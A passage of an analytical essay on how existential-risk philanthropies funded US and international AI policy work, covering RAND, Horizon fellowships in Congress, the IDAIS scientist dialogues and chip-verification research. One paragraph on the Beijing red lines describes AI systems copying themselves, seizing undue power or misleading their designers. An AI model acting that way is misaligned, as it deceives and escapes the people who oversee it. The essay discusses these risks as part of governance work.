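- require companies to protect their most powerful models from theft, perhaps starting with those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations;
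- have independent assessors examine these models before release, with unsafe ones possibly held back;
- let companies share safety problems without fear of penalties;
- make sellers of gene synthesis equipment and services check their customers;
- require screening of synthetic genetic material for its potential to cause disease.

The overlap is considerable, but "all six" is probably an overstatement. Cruz himself describes section 4 as requiring companies to hand over information about their models, whereas Alstott wanted outside assessments that might delay a release, which is a much stronger form of control. Matching proposals would also be weak evidence of who drafted the order, since officials may have already held the same views or taken them from someone else. The reports of written drafts are stronger evidence.

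Cruz's wider argument needs some caution. In his letter, he treats the order as a plan to censor speech and calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, although its money came mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz. But the timing of its grants to RAND was bound to raise questions, since $10.5 million of the $16 million it gave in 2023 came in the same month as the order.

Matheny could choose how to spend both gifts, neither of which was specifically for work on the order. Part of each went into a fund for research to inform policymakers. Advising the White House fits that purpose well, but RAND might have done it without the grants, because it runs four research centres for the federal government and both Matheny and Alstott had worked in the White House. The grants probably gave RAND more people and time to think about AI, but RAND already had access to officials, which is presumably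 one reason a donor would choose an established institution over a new one.

### Disagreement among the grantees

Such reporting led some critics to suggest that Open Philanthropy had too much influence over AI policy. Berger replied in the March 2024 review that people were right to ask hard questions and that the organisation wanted other funders to enter the field. He added that its grantees disagreed "profoundly" about how likely AI catastrophes were, what form they might take and how to prevent them.

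Open Philanthropy funded two groups that reached different conclusions about whether language models increase the risk of biological attacks. Researchers at one group found that the models could help people with little training to develop new pathogens. Researchers at the other, RAND, reported that current models did not increase the risk of an attack. Berger noted that the studies had looked at somewhat different conditions, so both might be right. But the first finding supports restrictions now, while the second makes it reasonable to keep testing and wait.

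Not all of RAND's experts shared the study's reassuring view. In the September testimony, Alstott told senators that existing models could already assist non-state groups with biological attacks capable of causing pandemics. RAND published the testimony as Alstott's personal opinion.

Grantees also disagreed about export controls. Paul Scharre of CNAS opposed the Biden administration's restrictions on semiconductor exports, while several CSET researchers supported them. This disagreement was about an actual policy, so it is perhaps better evidence of independence than a difference between two experiments.

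Researchers at CSET and Epoch disagreed about how AI laboratories' spending on computing power would grow. Andrew Lohn, whose work Open Philanthropy had supported at RAND before he joined CSET, argued that the growth was slowing and might soon level off. Researchers at Epoch expected spending to keep rising steeply. Because extra computing power has been a major source of improvement in AI, the two forecasts imply quite different capabilities for the best systems in a few years. A government that accepted Lohn's forecast would expect to have more time to prepare. Open Philanthropy gave both institutes general support and left their researchers to reach their own conclusions.

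Open Philanthropy held a competition for essays that might change its mind about AI risk. Berger noted that one of the prizes went to the Forecasting Research Institute, which had challenged the funder's thinking especially strongly.

All these examples come from the funder, which had an obvious interest in choosing favorable ones. They are still fairly convincing evidence that it did not require grantees to reach particular conclusions. Its influence over which questions they studied is harder to dismiss, because a think tank that can get money to study AI and pandemics will probably study them, even if it ends up finding little danger.

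Still, grantees could be sceptical of the fear that had motivated the donor. In March 2024, RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* summarised a discussion among five of its experts about whether the risks from AI might be catastrophic or even existential. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist described pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than "AI doom" and argued that killing every human would be much harder than people tend to assume.

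## How do privately funded fellowships place people in government?

Fellowships put specialists on the staff of congressional offices and federal agencies while a private donor pays their salaries. The practice is much older than the worry about AI. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. The existential-risk funders' main program is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places AI and biotechnology specialists in Washington.

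Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, traced the idea for the fellowship to a hiring problem at CSET in 2019. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, so it was safer to hire policy people and teach them some AI. Zwetsloot wanted to send the technical applicants somewhere to learn about government, but few programmes existed. Open Philanthropy agreed to house a trial fellowship, which it advertised in 2021. The first fellows started in 2022, and Horizon then took over as a separate organisation.

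### From application to office

Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), requires applicants to answer written questions, give references, sit interviews and complete a short paid work test. They need to know about a relevant technology, though they can have learned it through private study, and they don't need policy experience. Each applies for a placement in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank.

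Successful applicants train part-time from January to March, mostly online. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in technology policy.

Horizon fellows look for a host office in April and May. They choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Each office decides whether to accept them. Almost all fellows find a place, and most get several offers.

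The office gets a full-time specialist without paying a salary, which helps explain that success rate. Open Philanthropy noted in its 2021 call that TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. A year earlier, 100 congressional offices had been interested in 30 AAAS fellows.

Once the placement begins, Horizon pays the fellow, and the host directs and supervises the work. Most placements last a year and may be extended for a second. Recent graduates get six months and can go only to think tanks. The basic salary for the 2027 cohort is $78,000 for these junior fellows, $130,000 for most others and at least $190,000 for a new senior grade, with a further $17,000 towards benefits.

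In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. Horizon departed from this principle in mid-2026 with its AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to executive branch offices as quickly as possible to work on AI security. Fellows earn $170,000 to more than $200,000, and senior fellows at least $250,000, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026). The senior rate, which is above the ceiling of the general federal pay scale, makes sense for filling an urgent gap but is less suited to starting civil service careers.

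### Congress and the agencies

Fellows in Congress work for one member or for a committee. They research policy, brief members, prepare hearings and help draft bills, usually on a wide range of subjects. Fellows in the executive branch are more specialised. They analyse technical questions, write policy documents and coordinate with other agencies on carrying out laws. Security clearances are more common there, which can rule out fellows who are permanent residents but not citizens.

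Federal law generally forbids outsiders to pay executive branch employees for their government work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 provides one way round this by letting agencies borrow staff from state and local governments, universities and certain non-profits, normally for up to two years. The lender and the agency sign an agreement covering the person's duties and how the two organisations will split the cost, and the lender can go on paying the whole salary. While at the agency, the borrowed person must obey the main conflict-of-interest laws for federal employees.

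The 1970 Act covers executive agencies, the courts and some bodies that support Congress, such as the Library of Congress, but not members' own offices, which take outside fellows under House and Senate ethics rules. Press accounts of Horizon, including the Washington Examiner's, apply the Act too broadly when they describe it as the basis for Horizon's placements in Congress as well. Critics who want tighter limits on congressional fellows would have to persuade Congress to change its own rules, not just to amend the Act.

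### Who pays Horizon

Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first class in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release. The money went to fellows, some of their hosts and the programme's running costs. The class had 15 fellows, so the total comes to about $191,000 per fellow.

Good Ventures then gave Horizon $11.8 million for general support in 2023, according to tax filings compiled by Granted AI, a database of grants. This was more than Horizon spent in its first three years, for which Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists expenses of $222,005 in 2022, $4.2 million in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024, or $9.7 million in total.

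The same accounts suggest that the funder decided on the grant before the year in which the filings record it. Horizon reported revenue of $11.9 million for 2022 and $4.4 million for 2023. American non-profits usually count a firm pledge as income when the donor makes it, so Horizon probably had the pledge for this grant by the end of 2022.

Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was meant to become one funder among several. Horizon's finances make it hard to tell whether this has happened. Of its $13.1 million in revenue in 2024, $10.9 million came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's list of grants. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people direct gifts to a charity without being named in its tax filings, so the money may have come from many new donors or a few old ones. Foundations that gave under their own names gave much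 less. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, for instance, gave $75,000.

Horizon has also funded its competitors. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists Horizon grants of $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists.

### Where the fellows go, and how many stay

Only five of the 15 fellows in the first class went into government. Three joined federal agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Defense Department's policy office and the Department of Health and Human Services. Another went to Senator Martin Heinrich's office, and the fifth to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. The other ten fellows went to think tanks and other non-profits, including CSET, Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment.

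Horizon's 2025 cohort had 27 fellows, its largest up to then, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). By July 2026 Horizon counted more than 100 current and former fellows. Longterm Wiki reports that Horizon credits its programmes with moving over 150 people into technology policy in three years, but that figure covers more than the fellowship, since Horizon also runs workshops and advises people on careers.

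In late 2025 the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows that Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so the programme serves both parties. These fifteen are a small part of the total, though the count may leave out fellows on committee staffs.

In 2025 Horizon said that 100% of its alumni had gone on to full-time policy and public service jobs or to graduate programmes, according to PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. A year later it said that over 90% had moved into full-time policy and government roles. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that more people are leaving the field, since it does not appear to include graduate students.

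Some fellows stay on after their donor-funded year, in government-paid jobs that can last many years. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its AI fellow full-time, and fellows at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Commerce Department's export control bureau received offers to continue in government.

It is harder to say how many fellows would have entered government anyway. Horizon selects people who want policy careers, so a high share of them should end up in policy even if the fellowship makes little difference. Founders Pledge, a charity evaluator, assessed the programme in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* when Horizon had placed just over 50 people, and judged it too early to be confident about the effect on careers. All the fellows it interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. This is useful evidence, but fellows have good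 reason to think well of the programme. A better test would track how many applicants who narrowly missed selection found policy jobs without it.

### Politico's investigation

In October 2023, as Congress considered how to regulate AI, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

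Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead work on AI legislation. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed with Josh Hawley that companies should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come to Congress directly from OpenAI. Photographs from a closed Senate meeting with technology executives in September showed at least two Horizon fellows in the room.

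Politico also described a wider network of grantees, including RAND, whose role in Biden's executive order became public two months later. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist who later testified to the Senate, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had seen it, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said he made the request because the document was not final.

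Critics in the article complained about priorities and conflicts of interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought talk of human extinction would distract lawmakers from the harm AI systems already do through bias, misinformation, and threats to copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the fear of catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He also said Congress pays attention to technology so briefly that it may get only one chance to act, which is the strongest reason to think that concern about catastrophe might crowd out concern about present harms.

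Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and should not draft laws or brief members of Congress when their backers might gain. He saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had links to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He thought paying them through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the connection with Open Philanthropy.

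Stretton's rule would be hard to apply. Donors usually fund fellowships in subjects that interest them, so a strict version would rule out most of these programmes, including those that AAAS runs with scientific societies. Disclosure is a more modest demand, and Horizon already names its fellows and their hosts on its website. But Horizon cannot fully satisfy Skaggs while so much of its money comes through donor-advised funds.

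### Horizon's reply

Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not steer fellows to particular congressional offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that fellows' views on those risks varied. Horizon's fundraising policy requires it to refuse money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy had not played an active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even during the pilot, according to its spokesperson, Mike Levine.

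Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research. Heinrich's office and the House Science Committee stressed that their own staff supervised the fellows. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond.

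Supervision is a weaker safeguard for fellows than for most employees. Horizon exists because congressional offices lack people who understand AI, so a senior aide can decide which bill to write but may have to rely on the fellow to explain which dangers are serious. Zwetsloot acknowledged part of the problem when he said that offices should ideally have their own permanent experts and that he hoped programmes like Horizon's would become unnecessary.

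### Did the programme screen for views?

The 2021 announcement of the pilot, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship!*, listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" as one of three main selection criteria besides seniority. In *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the organisers said applicants also had to write a short statement on how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals. Asked in *AMA The new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* how the scheme differed from TechCongress and AAAS, they said they were particularly keen on fellows who shared the funder's focus on the long-term implications of AI and biotechnology.

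The pilot therefore selected partly for shared priorities, though that is not quite the same as screening for a belief that AI will cause a catastrophe. The announcement welcomed people who had never worked on longtermist causes, provided they wanted to in future, and an August 2022 version of the programme's description said it did not expect candidates to share any particular worldview. Still, someone who thought long-term risks were a distraction would have struggled to write the required statement. Two of the offices in Politico's article, Heinrich's and the Senate Commerce Committee's, had taken fellows from this first class.

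Zwetsloot's denial was about Horizon, which dropped the language about shared interests from its website and may well have dropped the test too. Its 2027 call for applicants with expertise doesn't mention long-term risk. But applicants also select themselves, and Horizon has advertised with *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI catastrophe, though it also recruits through universities. Horizon could easily run an anonymous survey of applicants and fellows that would show how far their views differ from those of other AI specialists, and whether selection widens the gap.

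### Did the fellows change what Congress did?

Politico showed that the fellows were in positions where they could influence legislation, but it did not identify a bill or hearing that would have been different without them. Some fellows worked on other things. Zwetsloot's examples in The Chronicle of Philanthropy included checking AI tools for equity, which is close to what Raji wanted, and helping to run the government's free COVID test programme.

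Later reporting by the Washington Examiner came closer to showing an effect. According to Horizon's own profiles, the fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had supported export controls, and the one at the export control bureau had studied whether such controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had contributed to the bill.

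These cases are suggestive, but many politicians support export controls because they worry about China's military. A senator with that concern might both write such a bill and want a fellow who understands chips. The newspaper also cited a person close to Horizon who said that fellows disagreed about export controls. Some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

More congressional offices want fellows than can have them, so researchers could separate fellows' influence from their hosts' existing opinions by comparing offices that got a fellow with those whose offers were turned down. If fellows steer Congress towards distant risks, offices with a fellow should afterwards devote a larger share of their AI bills, letters and hearing questions to catastrophe, and a smaller share to bias or privacy. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would need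 to include each office's record from before the fellow arrived, because fellows choose among their offers and those who worry about catastrophe may prefer members who already share the concern.

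## What international work was funded?

Horizon's fellows advise the American government, but its rules can do only so much if developers elsewhere ignore them. Strict rules might also let less careful countries take the lead, as Muehlhauser had feared. An agreement between countries would reduce that danger, and existential-risk funders have paid for work towards one, though they have spent far more on policy work in Washington. Open Philanthropy's grants for a series of scientific dialogues, a Canadian institute, a research programme at Oxford, the Tony Blair Institute and a European fellowship add up to about $8 million, slightly less than one three-year grant it made to CNAS. The real total is higher because GovAI, RAND and IAPS also do international work, often using general support grants.

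### Talks between Chinese and Western scientists

In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, AI scientists from China, America, Britain and several other countries met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They met shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit, and the scientists hoped to inform talks between governments, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

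Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped organise the meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The forum began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, and had become independent by May 2025, when FAR.AI published *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $1,167,513 for the forum's work on AI policy. Jaan Tallinn gave $500,000 for the dialogues in 2024 through a Survival and Flourishing Fund committee that chooses grants without taking applications. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which is not an existential-risk funder, gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. These gifts total about $2.1 million, all given after ChatGPT's release because the forum did not exist before then.

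The model is the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, which began in 1957 when the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Berger made the comparison in the March 2024 review, where he listed the first IDAIS meeting among the events that Open Philanthropy's grantees had contributed to.

Diplomats call such meetings "track II" because they run alongside official negotiations. The participants attend as individuals, so they can discuss a concession without committing their governments to it. Their shared technical training helps them agree on the dangers and on which remedies could work. Many also advise officials at home and can pass the ideas on. If governments later negotiate, they have some proposals that experts on both sides already consider workable. Heide, who had used the method, also studied it with Guest and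 Aird. Their paper *International AI safety dialogues* (2023) draws on comparable past events and research about track II diplomacy to advise organisers.

The scientists have issued a joint statement at each of the five dialogues so far.

| Dialogue | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global research and governance to stop uncontrolled development of the most advanced AI |
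| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" that no AI system may cross, and registration of the largest models with governments |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body to prepare for AI emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and money for research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety checks, red lines that countries can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
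| London, 2026 | Joint action by states against cyberattacks and biological misuse that AI makes easier |

The Beijing proposals were the most specific about what to forbid. The scientists wanted no AI system to copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. They also wanted no system to be able to consistently mislead its designers about its ability to do these things. Countries would have to pass an international audit of their rules to keep access to global markets, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A regulator would still have to decide what "unduly" means, and the signatories acknowledged that the red lines could have no effect until somebody developed tests for all of them.

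In Venice, the scientists proposed that any developer whose model passed a certain level of capability submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the developer was staying within the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also asked governments and philanthropists to fund research into ways of checking such claims.

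The London declaration was narrower. Its signatories warned that within a year, people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Rival governments may find this warning easier to act on than the red lines, because they all want to keep such tools from criminals and terrorists and can do so without halting work on their own most advanced systems.

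### Can talks among scientists change what governments do?

The main doubt about the dialogues is that no signatory can bind a government. When the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials in Beijing, the officials expressed enthusiasm, according to IDAIS, but this did not commit China to anything. Sixteen months later, in Shanghai, the scientists were still calling for red lines, which suggests that governments had not adopted the ones from Beijing.

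There is some evidence that officials at least read the statements, but it does not show that the statements changed any decisions. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Ya-Qin Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, had used them as a "critical and credible source of references" for policy. Zhang helped to found the dialogues, though, and did not name a policy. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, says in *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit* that it pointed to the Beijing meeting when it argued for red lines at the summit.

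Defenders of IDAIS can reply that the Pugwash scientists could not bind anyone either. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits their conferences with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, later treaties to curb the spread of nuclear weapons and limit missile defences, and the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice dialogue. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The test ban came in 1963, six years after the first Pugwash conference, so it would be unfair to write off IDAIS for having no treaty after three years.

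I find this reply only partly convincing. It shows that unofficial talks can help, but the test ban came less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which gave both governments a strong reason to negotiate. Pugwash may have supplied ideas that the two governments would have ignored in a calmer decade. Nuclear weapons also belonged to governments, whereas companies build most advanced AI. And if the London signatories are right that dangerous capabilities will spread within a year, six years is far too long to wait for the first treaty.

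The best argument for the dialogues is therefore that they help prepare for a crisis. They are cheap, at about $2 million, and let Chinese and American experts work out proposals before anyone urgently needs them. Some participants are also well placed to use the proposals. Signatories in Beijing included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, two Chinese companies that build AI models, and a researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai.

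During the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, China proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, but gave few details and no clear timetable, according to *Special Edition*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China. The IDAIS scientists signed their Shanghai statement on the sidelines of the same conference. I would not credit them with the proposal, since a government that wants more say in global rules has its own reasons to propose such an organisation.

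### Research on agreements and how to verify them

Much of the recent international research is about how one country could check that another was keeping its promises under an AI agreement. The Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground explosions largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and an AI agreement would face a similar difficulty.

Open Philanthropy was funding research on international politics well before ChatGPT. In 2018 it gave Oxford about $430,000 for Allan Dafoe's work on the "global politics of advanced artificial intelligence". Later grants were for more practical work. In July 2024 it gave a Canadian think tank $300,000 for a project that promotes cooperation on global AI risks, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation — Global AI Risks Initiative*. In March 2025 it recommended $5.4 million over four years for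 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative to set up a technical AI governance programme that supports students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics (Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*). The Oxford initiative also co-hosted the London dialogue.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), by RAND researchers and their co-authors, examines what it would take to verify compliance with rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. One such rule might require developers, before releasing a model widely, to test whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. An inspector would have to confirm that the developer had tested the same model it released and had reported the results truthfully. The inspector would also have to make sure that nobody was secretly training another model, either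 on spare chips in a known data centre or in a hidden one. These checks would have to be done without giving a rival country the chance to steal the model.

They identified six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. Devices outside them could intercept data passing between chips, or measure electricity use to see whether it matches the work the owner has declared. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Countries could start on those three soon, but it is unclear how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. The chip-based methods could eventually give stronger assurance, but each has unsolved technical problems.

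Funding for that work was scarce. As of early 2025, most of the specific problems had received little or no attention, and Baker and colleagues named only two partial exceptions, both funded by philanthropy. One was a $4.1 million round in 2024 for "flexHEGs", mechanisms added to AI chips that would check compliance with agreed rules while keeping the owner's data private. Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson paid for it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Tallinn separately gave $900,000 for prototypes that year. The other was Longview's plan, announced in 2025, to spend $2 million to $10 million on hardware-enabled mechanisms more generally.

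Gifts made or recommended by Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Tallinn and Longview, among others, helped fund RAND's study. The same few donors therefore paid for much of the hardware research and for part of the study that called for more of it. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings, and the case for more research looks reasonable on technical grounds, but it would be good if governments or less closely connected foundations funded some of the testing.

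In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed flexHEGs to support international governance. Longview's call, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, also covered export controls and gave the example of a chip that reveals which country it is in without giving its exact location. America could use such a chip to keep AI hardware out of China without any agreement. Export controls may get the technology built sooner because they already exist, but China would have good reason to distrust a device designed to enforce them.

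Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that countries could verify agreements with much less technology, because physical inspections of data centres can often replace tools that do not exist yet. If they are right, the main obstacle is a lack of political will, and talks between governments may matter more than better chips. But governments that refuse to let a rival's inspectors into their data centres might still accept a device that both sides had examined, so the hardware could make agreements easier to reach as well as to verify.

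Although there was no treaty for this research to inform, it is meant to ensure that governments have tested methods available if they ever want one. The CSET grant was similarly meant to put advisers in place before the US government needed them.

### Britain, the European Union and smaller countries

Policy work in Europe had more immediate uses because governments there were already writing rules. Markus Anderljung, who leads research at GovAI, served as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. He had also worked in Britain's Cabinet Office, advising on the country's approach to regulation, according to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*. GovAI had received Open Philanthropy money since long before ChatGPT, so earlier grants contributed at least as much to its part in the Code as any funding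 prompted by the chatbot.

Open Philanthropy made smaller grants for specific European projects. It gave Training for Good $461,069 for running costs and the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, about a sixth of what it had spent on Horizon's first class. In November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, it funded the Tony Blair Institute's general work on AI governance, according to Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance Initiatives*.

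The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that advises on EU policy, started with money from co-founder Steven Schuurman's Dreamery Foundation and from the Tanka Foundation, which together cover its basic costs for five years. CFG also lists support for particular programmes from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and from ARIA, a British government research agency. *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, which CFG published before the 2024 Seoul summit, focused on models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the level Alstott had suggested to American senators. CFG wanted governments to raise this threshold as larger models proved safe.

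Singapore has no company that rivals the leading American and Chinese AI developers, and has instead brought researchers together. The head of its AI safety institute, Kwok-Yan Lam, signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and Venice. In July 2026 the institute published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an updated list that includes how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

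Muehlhauser's team at Coefficient Giving, renamed "AI Governance & International Policy", now handles international work and is handing American policy to a separate team. In May 2026, two months before the name change, it hired Ed Williams, who had worked on data centre policy in the British civil service, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ed Williams*. The new name should make international work harder to neglect, but Coefficient has not published a budget for it.

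The team has also changed how it looks for projects. "International AI governance" was one of six subjects in an open call for proposals, where new grantees could typically expect $200,000 to $2 million a year. Coefficient closed the call in January 2026 so that staff could spend more time looking for important gaps themselves (Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*). This may produce larger and better-planned projects, but researchers in countries where Coefficient has few contacts could find it harder to get noticed.

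Britain may soon have another chance to bring governments together, through its presidency of the G20 group of large economies. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argued in December that Britain should use the presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, but that it would need both America and China to take part.

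## Did the money move from long-range research to near-term policy?

In 2020 Open Philanthropy had a reason to pay for research before campaigns. Muehlhauser called it "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would make the outcome better or worse. A donor who funds a think tank to argue for a licensing law risks not only wasting money if the think tank loses, but also doing harm if the law passes.

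A footnote to the 2020 post by Open Philanthropy works through the arithmetic. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is

(0.4 × 100) + (0.6 × 0) = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. A second grant has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is

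(0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 0) = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, yet it is worth only half as much as the first. Hits-based giving can absorb many grants that come to nothing, because each loses only its own cost. It can absorb far fewer that backfire, because they cancel out successes elsewhere. Open Philanthropy wanted a minimum amount of good per dollar, and sign uncertainty often pushed a governance goal below that minimum. Muehlhauser had run into the problem more often in governance than in technical research on AI safety.

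The same example shows why research looked worth funding. If a study could tell the funder beforehand whether the second grant would do harm, the funder would keep its $1 million in one case out of five and go ahead in the other four. The expected benefit would return to 40 units at an expected cost of $800,000, or $20,000 per unit before paying for the study. The answer would also apply to later grants with the same goal. No real study is so reliable, and one that takes five years may appear after the legislature has voted. But even a fairly unreliable answer can be worth a few scholars' salaries if it improves decisions about much larger sums.

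### From no list to twelve ideas

Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of "intermediate goals", meaning policies or other changes that would improve the eventual outcome of transformative AI, because its expectations about their effects were still changing too much. It did not even know whether faster AI progress in general would be good. Faster progress might speed up economic growth and make politics less of a fight over fixed shares, but it would also leave less time to make the technology safe.

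On 17 April 2023, four and a half months after ChatGPT's release, Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He presented the ideas as his own opinions, not his employer's, and said that none of them was original. Most of them dealt with "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

Three of the ideas dealt with computing hardware. The government would track the most advanced chips and require a licence to bring together enough of them to train a frontier model. The chips would have security features to check compliance with the rules or limit what their owners could do. Large computing clusters would have an emergency power switch that worked without a network. As far as Muehlhauser knew, most data centres lacked such a switch.

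Another four applied to the models. Developers would need a licence to build a frontier model, and would have to protect it from theft and test it thoroughly, with an independent auditor doing some of the testing. Export controls would cover the model as software. One possible threshold for these controls was training with as much computing power as $1 billion could buy in 2023.

The remaining five were government money for certain kinds of safety research, more money for information security, an antitrust exemption so that companies could cooperate on safety, mandatory reporting of some AI incidents, and clearer liability for harm.

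Some of the ideas depended on others. Security rules for frontier models would be hard to enforce unless the government knew who was building the models, and a developer with undeclared chips could escape most of the system. A legislator who picked only the two or three least controversial ideas might therefore get much less than a proportionate share of the benefit.

Muehlhauser still warned that any of the 12 might do more harm than good, and that nobody had worked any of them out in enough detail for immediate use. He left subsidies for American chipmaking and AI research off the list, though he had weakly favored them a year earlier. By April 2023 he weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they might bring transformative AI sooner, and he added that more analysis could change his mind again. In between, Congress had passed large chip subsidies in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

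He also left out new international agreements. He thought global regulation was necessary but had not seen a proposal that looked both feasible and effective. He expected more from the United States acting first and then persuading other countries to follow, as it had with its October 2022 controls on chip exports.

### Company standards and a call for proposals

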